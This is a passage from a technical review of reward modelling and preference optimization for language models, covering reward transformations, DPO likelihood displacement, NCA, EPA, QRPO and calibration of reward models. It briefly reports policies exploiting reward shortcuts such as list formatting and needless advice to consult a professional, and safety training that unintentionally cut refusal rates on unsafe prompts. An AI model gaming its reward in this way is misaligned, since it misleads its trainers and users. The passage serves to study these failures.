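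*GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward separately before adding them, then standardises the totals across the whole training batch. For example, a group might contain two responses scored on two pass-or-fail goals, with one response failing both. Standardising the summed rewards gives advantages of −1 and 1 whether the other response passes one goal or both. Standardising each goal first gives −1 and 1 if it passes one, and −2 and 2 if it passes both. The batch-wide step rescales all the totals together, so it preserves this difference.

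*BalCapRL* (2026) proves a related result about individual responses. If two responses have the same total reward but different mixtures of rewards, GRPO on the sum gives them the same advantage, while standardising each reward separately generally doesn't. Whether separate standardisation is an improvement depends on the goal, since a developer who has chosen the weights carefully and cares only about the total would want both responses to get the same advantage.

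Standardising each reward separately also changes the rewards' relative weights. If the developer gives reward k a weight of wₖ and its standard deviation within the group is σₖ, the effective weight is wₖ/σₖ. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* therefore calls the method a form of implicit reward weighting. For example, a formatting check might give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If one response in a group of eight fails, its advantage on that check is −2.65, but if four fail, each has an advantage of −1. The same mistake is penalised more when it is rare, even though the developer never chose this.

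### Averaging over prompts

Improving a policy on some prompts can make it worse on others, so its average performance depends on the size of each gain or loss. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units, and another slightly improves the answers to two other prompts, which is worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first adds far more value.

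There is a proof that no algorithm that sees only which response won each comparison can always find the most preferred model. Trade-offs between examples are common in practice. During one run of direct preference optimization, the average loss fell, but 27% of the validation examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't supply the missing information, because it infers gaps from how consistently people choose, and consistency doesn't measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the model gives both pairs a similar gap even though the health advice matters more.

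As an alternative, they asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. They then trained a model so that its reward gaps matched the stated amounts. On held-out judgments, its squared error was 56% lower than that of a model trained only on choices. Some advantage was likely, since only the first model had learned to predict amounts of money. Policies trained on the stated amounts also did better on preference benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which is stronger evidence that the amounts carry useful information. However, the labelers did not actually pay, so their answers may differ from what they would have paid.

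### Choosing a transformation deliberately

If the original gaps are unreliable or don't suit the goal, a developer can replace them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start by defining a good response as one that a rater would prefer to a chosen reference response. If the reference has reward r_ref(x), the Bradley–Terry probability that y is good is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)). They want a policy proportional to π₀ times this probability raised to the power 1/λ. Comparing that target with the formula for π* gives the reward to use in training:

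u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The new reward rises steeply below the reference level and flattens above it. Raising a response from 3 units below the reference level to that level adds 2.36 to the new reward, while raising it another 3 units adds only 0.64. Training therefore focuses on improving poor responses and does less to push scores to extremes, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

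Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At λ = 1, the original reward multiplies the odds of producing the better response by 10 relative to π₀, while the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01.

The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two goals, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The original rewards add up to the same total for both responses. If the judgments on the two goals are independent, the transformed rewards add up to the log of the probability that a response is good on both. That probability is 81% for the first response and about 45% for the second, so the first is favored by a factor of about 1.8.

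Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness data from Anthropic. The reference was a variation of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness, and an estimate of the 85th percentile of π₀'s rewards on each prompt for helpfulness. At every KL divergence they tested, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the original, as measured by both a larger reward model and a separate language model judge. The resulting policies also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. When the team combined the two goals, the transformed rewards improved both training and best-of-n selection.

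The reference level was essential when applying the log-sigmoid, which hurt performance without a reference level for each prompt. A curved transformation acts differently on high and low scores, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt then affects training. Subtracting the reference level without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to performance, as the theory predicts for a constant that depends only on the prompt.

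In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) remove that constant by replacing each reward with its quantile reward, counting ties as half. They call the result a calibrated reward, although it isn't a probability calibrated against human choices. When individual responses are very unlikely, the quantile reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under π₀, so its initial variance is 1/12 for every prompt. A reward model can then no longer slow the start of training by giving common responses similar rewards.

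The developer then applies a second transformation to suit how the policy will be used. Without this step, training on the quantile u targets the ordinary win rate. If users will receive the best of four responses, the policy benefits from occasional excellent responses, because users never see the other three. Balashankar and colleagues found that exp(10u) worked almost as well in this case as the best transformation they could compute. To protect against an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the most harmful response, they used −exp(−10u), which puts most of the emphasis on the worst responses.

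These choices were tested on PaLM 2 models trained with PPO, using quantiles estimated from 100 responses per prompt. Compared with the best alternative, the best-of-4 win rate rose by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, and the win rate when an attacker keeps the worst response rose by up to 5%. Without a second transformation, quantile rewards performed about as well as GRPO on the ordinary win rate and needed no extra samples during training.

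Estimating the quantiles introduces some error. With 100 samples, all estimates for a prompt are guaranteed to be within 0.14 of the true quantiles with 95% probability. A strong second transformation can greatly magnify a modest error. For example, an error of 0.1 in u changes exp(10u) by a factor of 2.7.

Quantile rewards also discard any information in the original gaps about how much the differences between answers matter. If π₀'s answers to a prompt are all about equally good, their quantile rewards still range from 0 to 1, as they do for a prompt where some answers are dangerous.

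## Training a policy on reward gaps alone

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Its loss, like the Bradley–Terry loss, depends only on the gap between two responses' rewards, so both rewards can rise or fall together without changing it. This is harmless when a reward model only has to choose between answers to one prompt. In a policy, however, such a shift changes the responses' probabilities, and if both become less likely, the language model must produce other responses more often.

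### From the best policy to a loss

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective is π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)/Z(x). To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues solve this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

The last term is intractable, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Now let π be the policy in training, and define its implicit reward as

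r̂(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Putting implicit rewards into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from π and two from π₀, and language models compute these directly. Training needs no sampling and can run on a fixed dataset.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data determine every gap, the policy with the lowest loss is π*. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the implicit rewards of π* are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the true rewards minus log Z.

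A policy's probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the level of its implicit rewards. Specifically, the average of exp(r̂/λ) over draws from π₀ must equal 1. This condition involves all possible responses, but the loss for each pair involves only two.

### Lower loss with a less likely chosen response

Suppose λ = 0.1 and two responses both start with a log-probability of −10. Their implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. After training, the chosen response has fallen to −12 and the rejected one to −15. Their implicit rewards are now −0.2 and −0.5, so the gap is 0.3 and the loss has fallen to 0.55. But the policy is now 7.4 times less likely to generate the chosen response. The loss would also be 0.55 if the chosen response had risen to −9 and the rejected one had fallen to −12.

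*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses. It calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fall sharply on test data, so displacement isn't confined to the training pairs.

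Training should sometimes make a chosen response less likely. In the three-response example, B is chosen whenever an annotator prefers it to A, but π* lowers B's probability from 30% to 29% at λ = 1, and to 16% at λ = 0.5, because C is even better. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single DPO training step raises a response's likelihood if its true chance of winning its comparisons exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. At the start of training, the implied chance is 50% for every response, so a response that wins 40% of its comparisons becomes less likely even though annotators often choose it.

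Displacement also occurs when there is only one pair, which this doesn't explain. If the policy had a separate logit for each response, training on one pair would always make the chosen response more likely. But a language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of its internal summary of the text and a vector for that token. For a pair of one-token responses, a training step moves the summary in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also changes the logits of all the other tokens.

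For instance, suppose the token vectors have two components, with No at (−1, 0), Never at (−1.5, 1) and Yes at (1, 0). Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the summary in the direction (0.5, −1). A full step in this direction has the following effect:

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| Never (rejected) | −1.75 | 5% | 1% |
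| Yes | +0.5 | 10% | 24% |

No and Never both have a negative meaning, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's leaves a direction that points away from that meaning. Training widens the gap between No and Never as intended, but Yes gains most of the probability.

Razin and colleagues found the same behavior in real language models. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement and had it answer in one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and Yes was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

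For longer responses, they derived a score that uses the model's internal summaries to predict displacement. Let S_w and S_l be the sums of the summaries at each position of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is the inner product of S_w and S_l minus the squared length of S_w, so it is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed from group to group. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

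The most worrying result came from safety training. The team sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from models that already refused most such prompts, and labeled refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the training was meant only to make the models refuse unsafe prompts.

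Adding a loss term that directly raises the likelihood of chosen responses prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO often improves performance there.

### How often trained policies rank pairs correctly

DPO widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, but the policy generates text from its actual probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

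Ranking responses by implicit reward can give a different order from ranking them by probability. Suppose π₀ gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training changes these to −58 and −53. At λ = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, which is the right order, but the policy still produces the rejected response about 150 times as often as the chosen one.

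If π₀ favors the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the gap in implicit reward reaches λc. Chen, Malladi and colleagues express this as a condition on the loss, which must be at most −log σ(λc). At λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.31 when c = 10 and 0.007 when c = 50. The log-probabilities of long responses under π₀ can easily differ by 50 nats, so a policy can have a small average loss and still rank many pairs incorrectly.

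The team also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share p of raters prefer the chosen response, the best policy satisfies

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [π₀(y_w|x)/π₀(y_l|x)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/λ).

With p = 73% and λ = 0.1, the last factor is about 22,000, enough to overcome a 10-nat preference for the wrong response. On a dataset where several people had judged each pair, a perfectly trained model would typically rank 93% to 99% of the pairs correctly, depending on the model. Four public preference-tuned models ranked only 40% to 42% correctly.

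Length explains part of this shortfall, because chosen responses tend to be longer and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Averaging log-probabilities per token raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%, still little better than chance. Training Pythia 2.8B with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that π₀ ranked wrongly by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss fell mainly because gaps widened on pairs that π₀ already ranked correctly.

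A policy with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers, since it may rarely write either response in a pair. Even π* ranks responses in the wrong order in the three-response example at λ = 3. During DPO training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the policy's own answers rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

### Classifying one response at a time

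One way to fix the level is to give each response its own target. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, developed two losses that differ mainly in whether they do this. Both start from K responses to a prompt with known rewards r₁, …, r_K, and convert the rewards into weights

qᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ),

where τ is a temperature for the known rewards. If r̂ᵢ is the implicit reward of response i, the losses are

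InfoNCA loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ log[exp r̂ᵢ / Σⱼ exp r̂ⱼ],

NCA loss = −Σᵢ [qᵢ log σ(r̂ᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂ᵢ)].

InfoNCA trains the policy to identify which of K responses came from π*, the best policy for the known rewards. Adding a constant to every r̂ᵢ leaves the InfoNCA loss unchanged. With two responses, the loss approaches the DPO loss as τ goes to zero.

NCA considers one response at a time and trains the policy to tell whether it came from π* or π₀. This is the binary form of noise-contrastive estimation, with the constant for each prompt included in the implicit reward. The first term of its loss pushes r̂ᵢ up and the second pushes it down, and they balance when

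r̂ᵢ = log(K qᵢ).

For a single pair with τ close to zero, the target for the chosen response is log 2, or 0.69. At λ = 0.1, reaching that target raises the response's log-probability by 6.9 nats, from −10 to about −3.1. The rejected response has no finite target, so the loss keeps lowering its log-probability.

The accuracy of this level depends on the responses used to set it. K qᵢ equals exp(rᵢ/τ) divided by its average over the K responses, and this average estimates Z(x). The theory assumes that the responses come from π₀, but preference datasets often take them from other language models. If all K responses are worse than what π₀ usually writes, NCA still raises the probability of the best one.

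In experiments, NCA raised the likelihood of chosen responses while DPO lowered it. The effect on quality depended on the task. Chen, He and colleagues trained two models on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems and averaged their scores over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

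In this dataset the chosen response is often a correct solution, so lowering its probability trains the model away from correct solutions. On general instructions, with four scored responses per prompt, NCA had no clear advantage over InfoNCA. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52 and DPO 7.34. In comparisons with DPO's answers, people preferred NCA's 59.4% of the time and InfoNCA's 56.9%. The gains over DPO on this task therefore came mostly from using all four responses and their scores, which both NCA and InfoNCA do.

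### Comparing with responses to other prompts

Another approach is to add more responses to each comparison, as Hong and colleagues do in Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), presented at ICML 2025. They argue that DPO may fail to reach π* because the Bradley–Terry fit need not be unique.

An initial experiment tested whether DPO learns sensible rewards for responses outside its training pairs. It used answers written for other prompts, such as a recipe in reply to a question about history. People would almost never prefer these answers, so their implicit rewards should be far below those of ordinary rejected responses. After DPO training, they were not substantially lower than the rewards of ordinary rejected responses.

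EPA includes these mismatched answers in the loss:

loss = −log( exp r̂(x, y_w) / [exp r̂(x, y_w) + exp r̂(x, y_l) + Σ exp r̂(x, y′)] ),

where y′ runs over responses to other prompts in the same training batch. Without the last sum, this is the DPO loss. The mismatched answers cost nothing to collect, although computing their probabilities takes extra time and memory.

EPA compares the chosen response with unrelated answers as well as with the rejected one, so its loss penalises a policy that lowers the implicit rewards of both responses while leaving those of the unrelated answers unchanged. It still doesn't determine the absolute level of the implicit rewards, because a constant added to all of them for one prompt cancels.

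The theory behind EPA assumes that the probability that people prefer response y to every other possible response to prompt x is exp(r(x, y)) divided by the sum of exp(r(x, y′)) over all responses y′. Under this energy-based model, the best-fitting reward is unique up to an added constant for each prompt. The model extends Plackett–Luce from a short list of responses to everything a language model could write, which requires the sum to be finite.

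That requirement is demanding because nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ or so possible responses of 100 tokens are nonsense. To keep them from outweighing one good answer, their rewards would have to be about 1,080 lower, so an annotator would prefer a given nonsense response about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ comparisons. The theory also treats each chosen response as a draw from this distribution over best responses, which Hong and colleagues defend as a good approximation. Their proof that the estimation error vanishes requires an unlimited number of negative examples generated in a particular way, but the actual loss uses a handful chosen by a rule of thumb.

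The method can still work as a practical loss. Hong and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and measured how often GPT-4-turbo preferred its answers to its own, adjusting for length:

| Training data | DPO | InfoNCA | NCA | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses per prompt | 17.4% | same as DPO | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| Four responses per prompt | – | 17.3% | 15.1% | 22.0% |

The mismatched answers were useful only alongside ordinary rejected responses. Training with mismatched answers alone gave a win rate of 9.4%, barely above the initial model's 8.2%. Adding more of them didn't consistently help. With two responses per prompt, the win rate fell from 21.1% with one mismatched answer to 16.6% with six.

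A simpler change to DPO was about as effective. Requiring the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin raised DPO's win rate to 22.3%, and the same change raised EPA's to 23.0%. The main results also used the same λ for every method. The best checkpoint for each method was the one with the highest score on MT-Bench, which is one of the two reported benchmarks.

### Making the partition function known

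The most direct way to set the level is to compute Z(x) and use it in training. With ordinary rewards, estimating Z(x) is impractical when λ is small, because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average of exp(r/λ). Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards are standard Gaussian and λ = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

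They avoid the problem by replacing the reward with the quantile reward F(y|x), as InfAlign does for other reasons. Under π₀, quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when ties are negligible, so the partition function is the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/λ) du = λ(e^(1/λ) − 1).

The method, QRPO, then trains the implicit reward to match its exact value under π*:

loss = [F(y|x) − λ log Z − r̂(x, y)]².

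This method needs only one response at a time, a reward model to score it, and some responses from π₀ to estimate its quantile. At λ = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and λ log Z is 0.77. A response at the 91st percentile has a target of 0.14, so its log-probability should rise by 1.4 nats. A response at the 45th percentile has a target of −0.32, so its log-probability should fall by 3.2 nats. The best possible response becomes only about ten times as likely as under π₀.

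λ log Z also determines when a chosen response should become less likely. Only the top 23% of responses drawn from π₀ should gain probability at λ = 0.1, the top 5% at λ = 0.01 and the top 1% at λ = 0.001. In one preference dataset, the average quantile was 0.91 for chosen responses and 0.45 for rejected ones. As the formula predicts, QRPO made chosen responses more likely at λ = 0.1, but made both chosen and rejected responses less likely at λ = 0.01 and below.

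Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and selected the best using validation data. REBEL, one of the alternatives, fits differences in implicit reward to differences in the scores of a reward model, so it uses the size of each gap but leaves the level free. SimPO drops π₀ and compares average log-probabilities per token. The first four rows of the table give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last gives the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems:

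| Model and task | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 32.7% |

QRPO matched or beat every alternative in these tests, although its lead over the best of them was often small.

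### Whether a fixed level improves the policy

The running example shows how strongly each loss constrains the level. The table assumes λ = 0.1, two mismatched answers whose probabilities don't change, and quantile rewards of 0.91 and 0.45. The QRPO column shows the average loss over the two responses.

| Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | DPO | NCA | EPA | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10, −10 (start) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.061 |
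| −12, −15 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 0.074 |
| −9, −12 | 0.55 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.008 |

DPO's loss is the same for the last two rows. NCA's loss is only slightly lower for the last row, and it still improves when both responses become less likely. Under EPA and QRPO, that change gives a worse loss than no training. But EPA's loss would also improve if the mismatched answers became less likely by the same factor as the chosen response.

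The experiments support a fixed level most clearly for tasks with correct answers. NCA produced large gains on reasoning problems, while DPO made the larger model worse. QRPO's advantage over DPO on programming problems was smaller, at 2.5 percentage points.

For general conversation, the evidence is mixed. NCA scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench in the experiments of Chen, He and colleagues, but lower in those of Hong and colleagues, who used a fixed λ that may not have suited NCA. In both sets of experiments, InfoNCA, which leaves the level free, scored higher than NCA on MT-Bench. EPA, which also leaves the level free, outperformed NCA.

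QRPO's advantage over REBEL is the closest to a direct test of whether the reward level helps, because both methods use scores from the same reward model. But QRPO also converts the scores to quantiles, so the level may not explain the whole difference. Both methods were less prone than DPO and SimPO to favor longer answers, which suggests that this benefit came from using the scores themselves.

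The exact value of Z may also matter less than the theory suggests. QRPO's best models on Magpie-Air estimated quantiles from only one π₀ response per prompt. The estimate is then 1 if the training response scores at least as high as that response, and 0 otherwise. These estimates still average to the correct quantile, so the policy can learn from them, but each target is crude.

Matrenok and colleagues obtained their best chat results at λ = 0.0003, where the training responses, including the chosen ones, mostly became less likely. The policy improved because probability moved to better responses outside the dataset, but the loss does not directly control where it goes. With small λ, the models improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply.

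Matrenok and colleagues therefore recommend a larger λ for models that must handle many tasks, with several rounds of training, each on new responses from the latest policy. For a fixed reward, N rounds at λ lead to the same best policy as one round at λ/N, if each round uses the previous policy as its new π₀. The new responses show where probability has moved, so the next round can correct a shift toward bad answers.

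## Whether a reward gap is a trustworthy probability

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. Developers can ignore this percentage if they only want the best candidate, but they need it to judge how far to trust that choice. They then have to check it against data, because the scale of the scores depends on an assumption about annotator noise.

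### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, and a reward model gives the pair the correct gap of 1. Tripling every reward widens the gap to 3, which the formula converts to 95%. Responses are still ranked in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. But the predicted chance that an annotator prefers B is now 5%, when the actual rate is 27%.

Calibrated probabilities can also be useless. If the two responses come in random order, giving the first a 50% chance of being preferred every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. A developer therefore has to measure accuracy and calibration separately.

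### Calibration for pairs and for larger sets

Pairwise calibration is a requirement on averages. For example, responses given a 70% chance of winning a pair should win about 70% of the time. Suppose a model gives 70% to two equal-sized groups of pairs, and the true win rates are 60% in one group and 80% in the other. The model is calibrated because the average win rate is 70%, even though its probability is wrong for every pair.

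Top-1 calibration applies to larger sets of responses. It requires that, of all the responses the model gives probability p of being the best in their set, a fraction p are the best. The Plackett–Luce model converts a Bradley–Terry model's rewards into these probabilities.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, arrange such requirements in a hierarchy. The strictest is full-rank calibration, which requires that, among all cases where a model predicts the same distribution over orders, each order occurs as often as predicted. It implies both pairwise and top-1 calibration, but neither of these implies the other. In one of their examples, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but the model gives probability one-third each to 1–2–3, 2–1–3 and 3–1–2, and zero to the rest. Each item comes first with the correct probability of one-third, but the model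 gives item 1 a two-thirds probability of ranking above item 3, when the true probability is one-half.

The reverse happens with the raters who split evenly between A–B–C and C–B–A, since equal rewards for all three responses are pairwise calibrated but not top-1 calibrated.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by their probability, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

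ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |observed frequency in bin b − average predicted probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 60 pairs have an average prediction of 70% and an observed frequency of 65%, while another 40 have an average prediction of 90% and an observed frequency of 75%. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15, or 9 percentage points. The result depends on the choice of bins, and opposite errors within a bin cancel.

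Preference datasets also list the winner first, so the first response always wins unless this is corrected. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore includes every pair in both orders with opposite labels. It also evaluates models that give a range for the preference probability, penalising lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low.

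### Rescaling by one temperature

The simplest way to correct miscalibrated gaps is to divide them all by one positive number T, so that the preference probability becomes σ(gap/T). T is also called a temperature, but it is separate from the λ used to train or sample from a policy. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average loss on held-out pairs. A T above 1 moves the probabilities toward 50%, and a T below 1 does the opposite. For the tripled rewards, T = 3 restores the correct 73%.

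Dividing reward gaps by the temperature T doesn't change their signs or their order by size, so it can correct a model's confidence in a choice but can't change the choice. *Safety-Flag* (2026) shows this in language models used as content moderators. All the general-purpose models were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Using one fitted temperature per model cut each model's ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left its error rates unchanged. Rescaling also didn't change the results of sending the least confident cases to a human reviewer, because the same cases were still the least confident.

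One temperature can't correct opposite errors either. Suppose a reward model's gaps are twice as wide as they should be for code and half as wide for poems. Setting T = 2 corrects the code gaps but halves the poem gaps again, so a pair of poems with a true gap of 1 gets a gap of 0.25, which gives a probability of 56% instead of 73%. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models that choose among listed options, fits an additional temperature for each type of question. According to the paper, this still can't help when one data source is overconfident and another of the same type is underconfident.

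Groups of annotators can also differ in consistency. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of annotators who share values, and its rewards also depend on those values. A reward gap of 2 then means 88% agreement in a group with T = 1 and 62% in a group with T = 4.

Platt scaling adds a constant, giving σ(a · gap + b). If the order of the two responses is arbitrary, b should be zero, because otherwise the predicted probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A don't add up to one. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on everyday interactions with users, fits a and b on half of a benchmark and measures ECE on the other half. It reports good calibration for choosing between two responses. That result tests the rescaled gaps, so it doesn't establish that the original gaps were the right size.

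### Measurements on reward models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported an early measurement that grouped held-out pairs by their original reward gaps and checked how often the higher-scoring response had won. For reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, the win rate followed the logistic curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning the higher-scoring response won a little more often than the gap implied.

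The team relied on this result when it used the scores for reinforcement learning. If the gaps are calibrated, a rise in reward corresponds to a predictable win rate, and each unit of reward is worth about 174 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The team trusted this conversion only for scores within the tested range and responses similar to the training data.

The dataset also left out the closest comparisons, because the team discarded those that crowdworkers gave the weakest preference rating. If the reward model were tested on those pairs too, it would probably be overconfident. The probabilities also describe the choices of these particular crowdworkers, who agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

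Thies and colleagues tested top-1 calibration on a wider range of reward models using RewardBench 2, which gives four responses to each prompt, one of them correct. They converted the rewards of Bradley–Terry models on the benchmark's public leaderboard into top-1 probabilities and calculated ECE with ten bins. They excluded the Ties category, which allows several correct answers.

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. Ranking the models by ECE gave a similar order to ranking them by overall benchmark score. The two rankings agreed most for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic, and least for Math and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, which a score can track, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical solution entirely wrong.

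A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model can pick the best response, since a model that gave each of the four responses a 25% chance would have an ECE of zero and no ability to choose between them. ECE on unadjusted rewards also penalises a model whose only fault is the scale of its rewards, which a single temperature could fix. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each reward by the sum of the four, which doesn't give valid probabilities when some are negative, so the rewards were presumably exponentiated first.

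RewardBench 2 also measures correctness rather than agreement with annotators. Suppose 73% of annotators choose the correct response in every pair. A reward model that predicts this percentage exactly would always rank the correct response higher, but would give it a probability of only 73%, so the model would look badly underconfident on a benchmark with verified answers.

Using one score per item may itself harm calibration. In another experiment, on rankings of films and political parties, Thies and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every pair of items. These classifiers gave the best-calibrated pairwise probabilities of any method tested, but converting their outputs into a single Plackett–Luce strength for each item made the calibration poor.

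### Decisions that need a probability

The probability matters when a developer has to weigh the chance of a mistake against the cost of avoiding it. Suppose a wrong automatic choice costs $10 and asking a person, who always chooses correctly, costs $2. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 20%. For a pair with a true gap of 1, that chance is 27%, so the system should ask. If the rewards are tripled, the predicted chance falls to 5%, so the system chooses automatically, at an average cost of $2.70 instead of $2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a separate calibration step for such uses, including safety checks and deciding which model should handle a request.

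A developer who has people review a fixed 10% of pairs doesn't need calibrated probabilities, only to know which pairs have the narrowest reward gaps. The order of the rewards isn't enough to determine that. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 0 and 1, while two responses to another score 2 and 2.9. The second pair has the narrower gap. Cubing every reward preserves the order of all four responses, but the gaps become 1 and about 16.4, so the first pair would go to review instead.

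The reviewer can also be a stronger model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model during training and send the pairs it is uncertain about to a language model judge, which is slower but handles unfamiliar inputs better. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

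But the least certain choice isn't always the one that would benefit most from a better evaluation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested ways to pick which quarter of 500 prompts should get one. Picking by the margin between a judge's scores captured only 5% of the best possible gain. Asking the judge for confidence intervals and picking by their width captured 26%. A narrow margin may mean that two answers are almost equally good, in which case a better evaluation adds little.

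Deciding when to stop searching for an answer requires an estimate of the absolute chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching 99% takes 7 attempts when p is 50%, but 44 when p is 10%. A system that estimates p as 50% when it is actually 10% would stop after 7 attempts, with only a 52% chance of having found a correct answer.

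*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applies this idea to process reward models, which score partial solutions to a problem. It adjusts their scores to match the actual chance of reaching a correct final answer, then uses the adjusted scores to decide how many attempts to make. This reduced computation on mathematics benchmarks while maintaining accuracy, and calibration was crucial to the result. Pairwise comparisons alone couldn't supply these probabilities, because the better of two responses can still be wrong.

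### Representing disagreement among annotators

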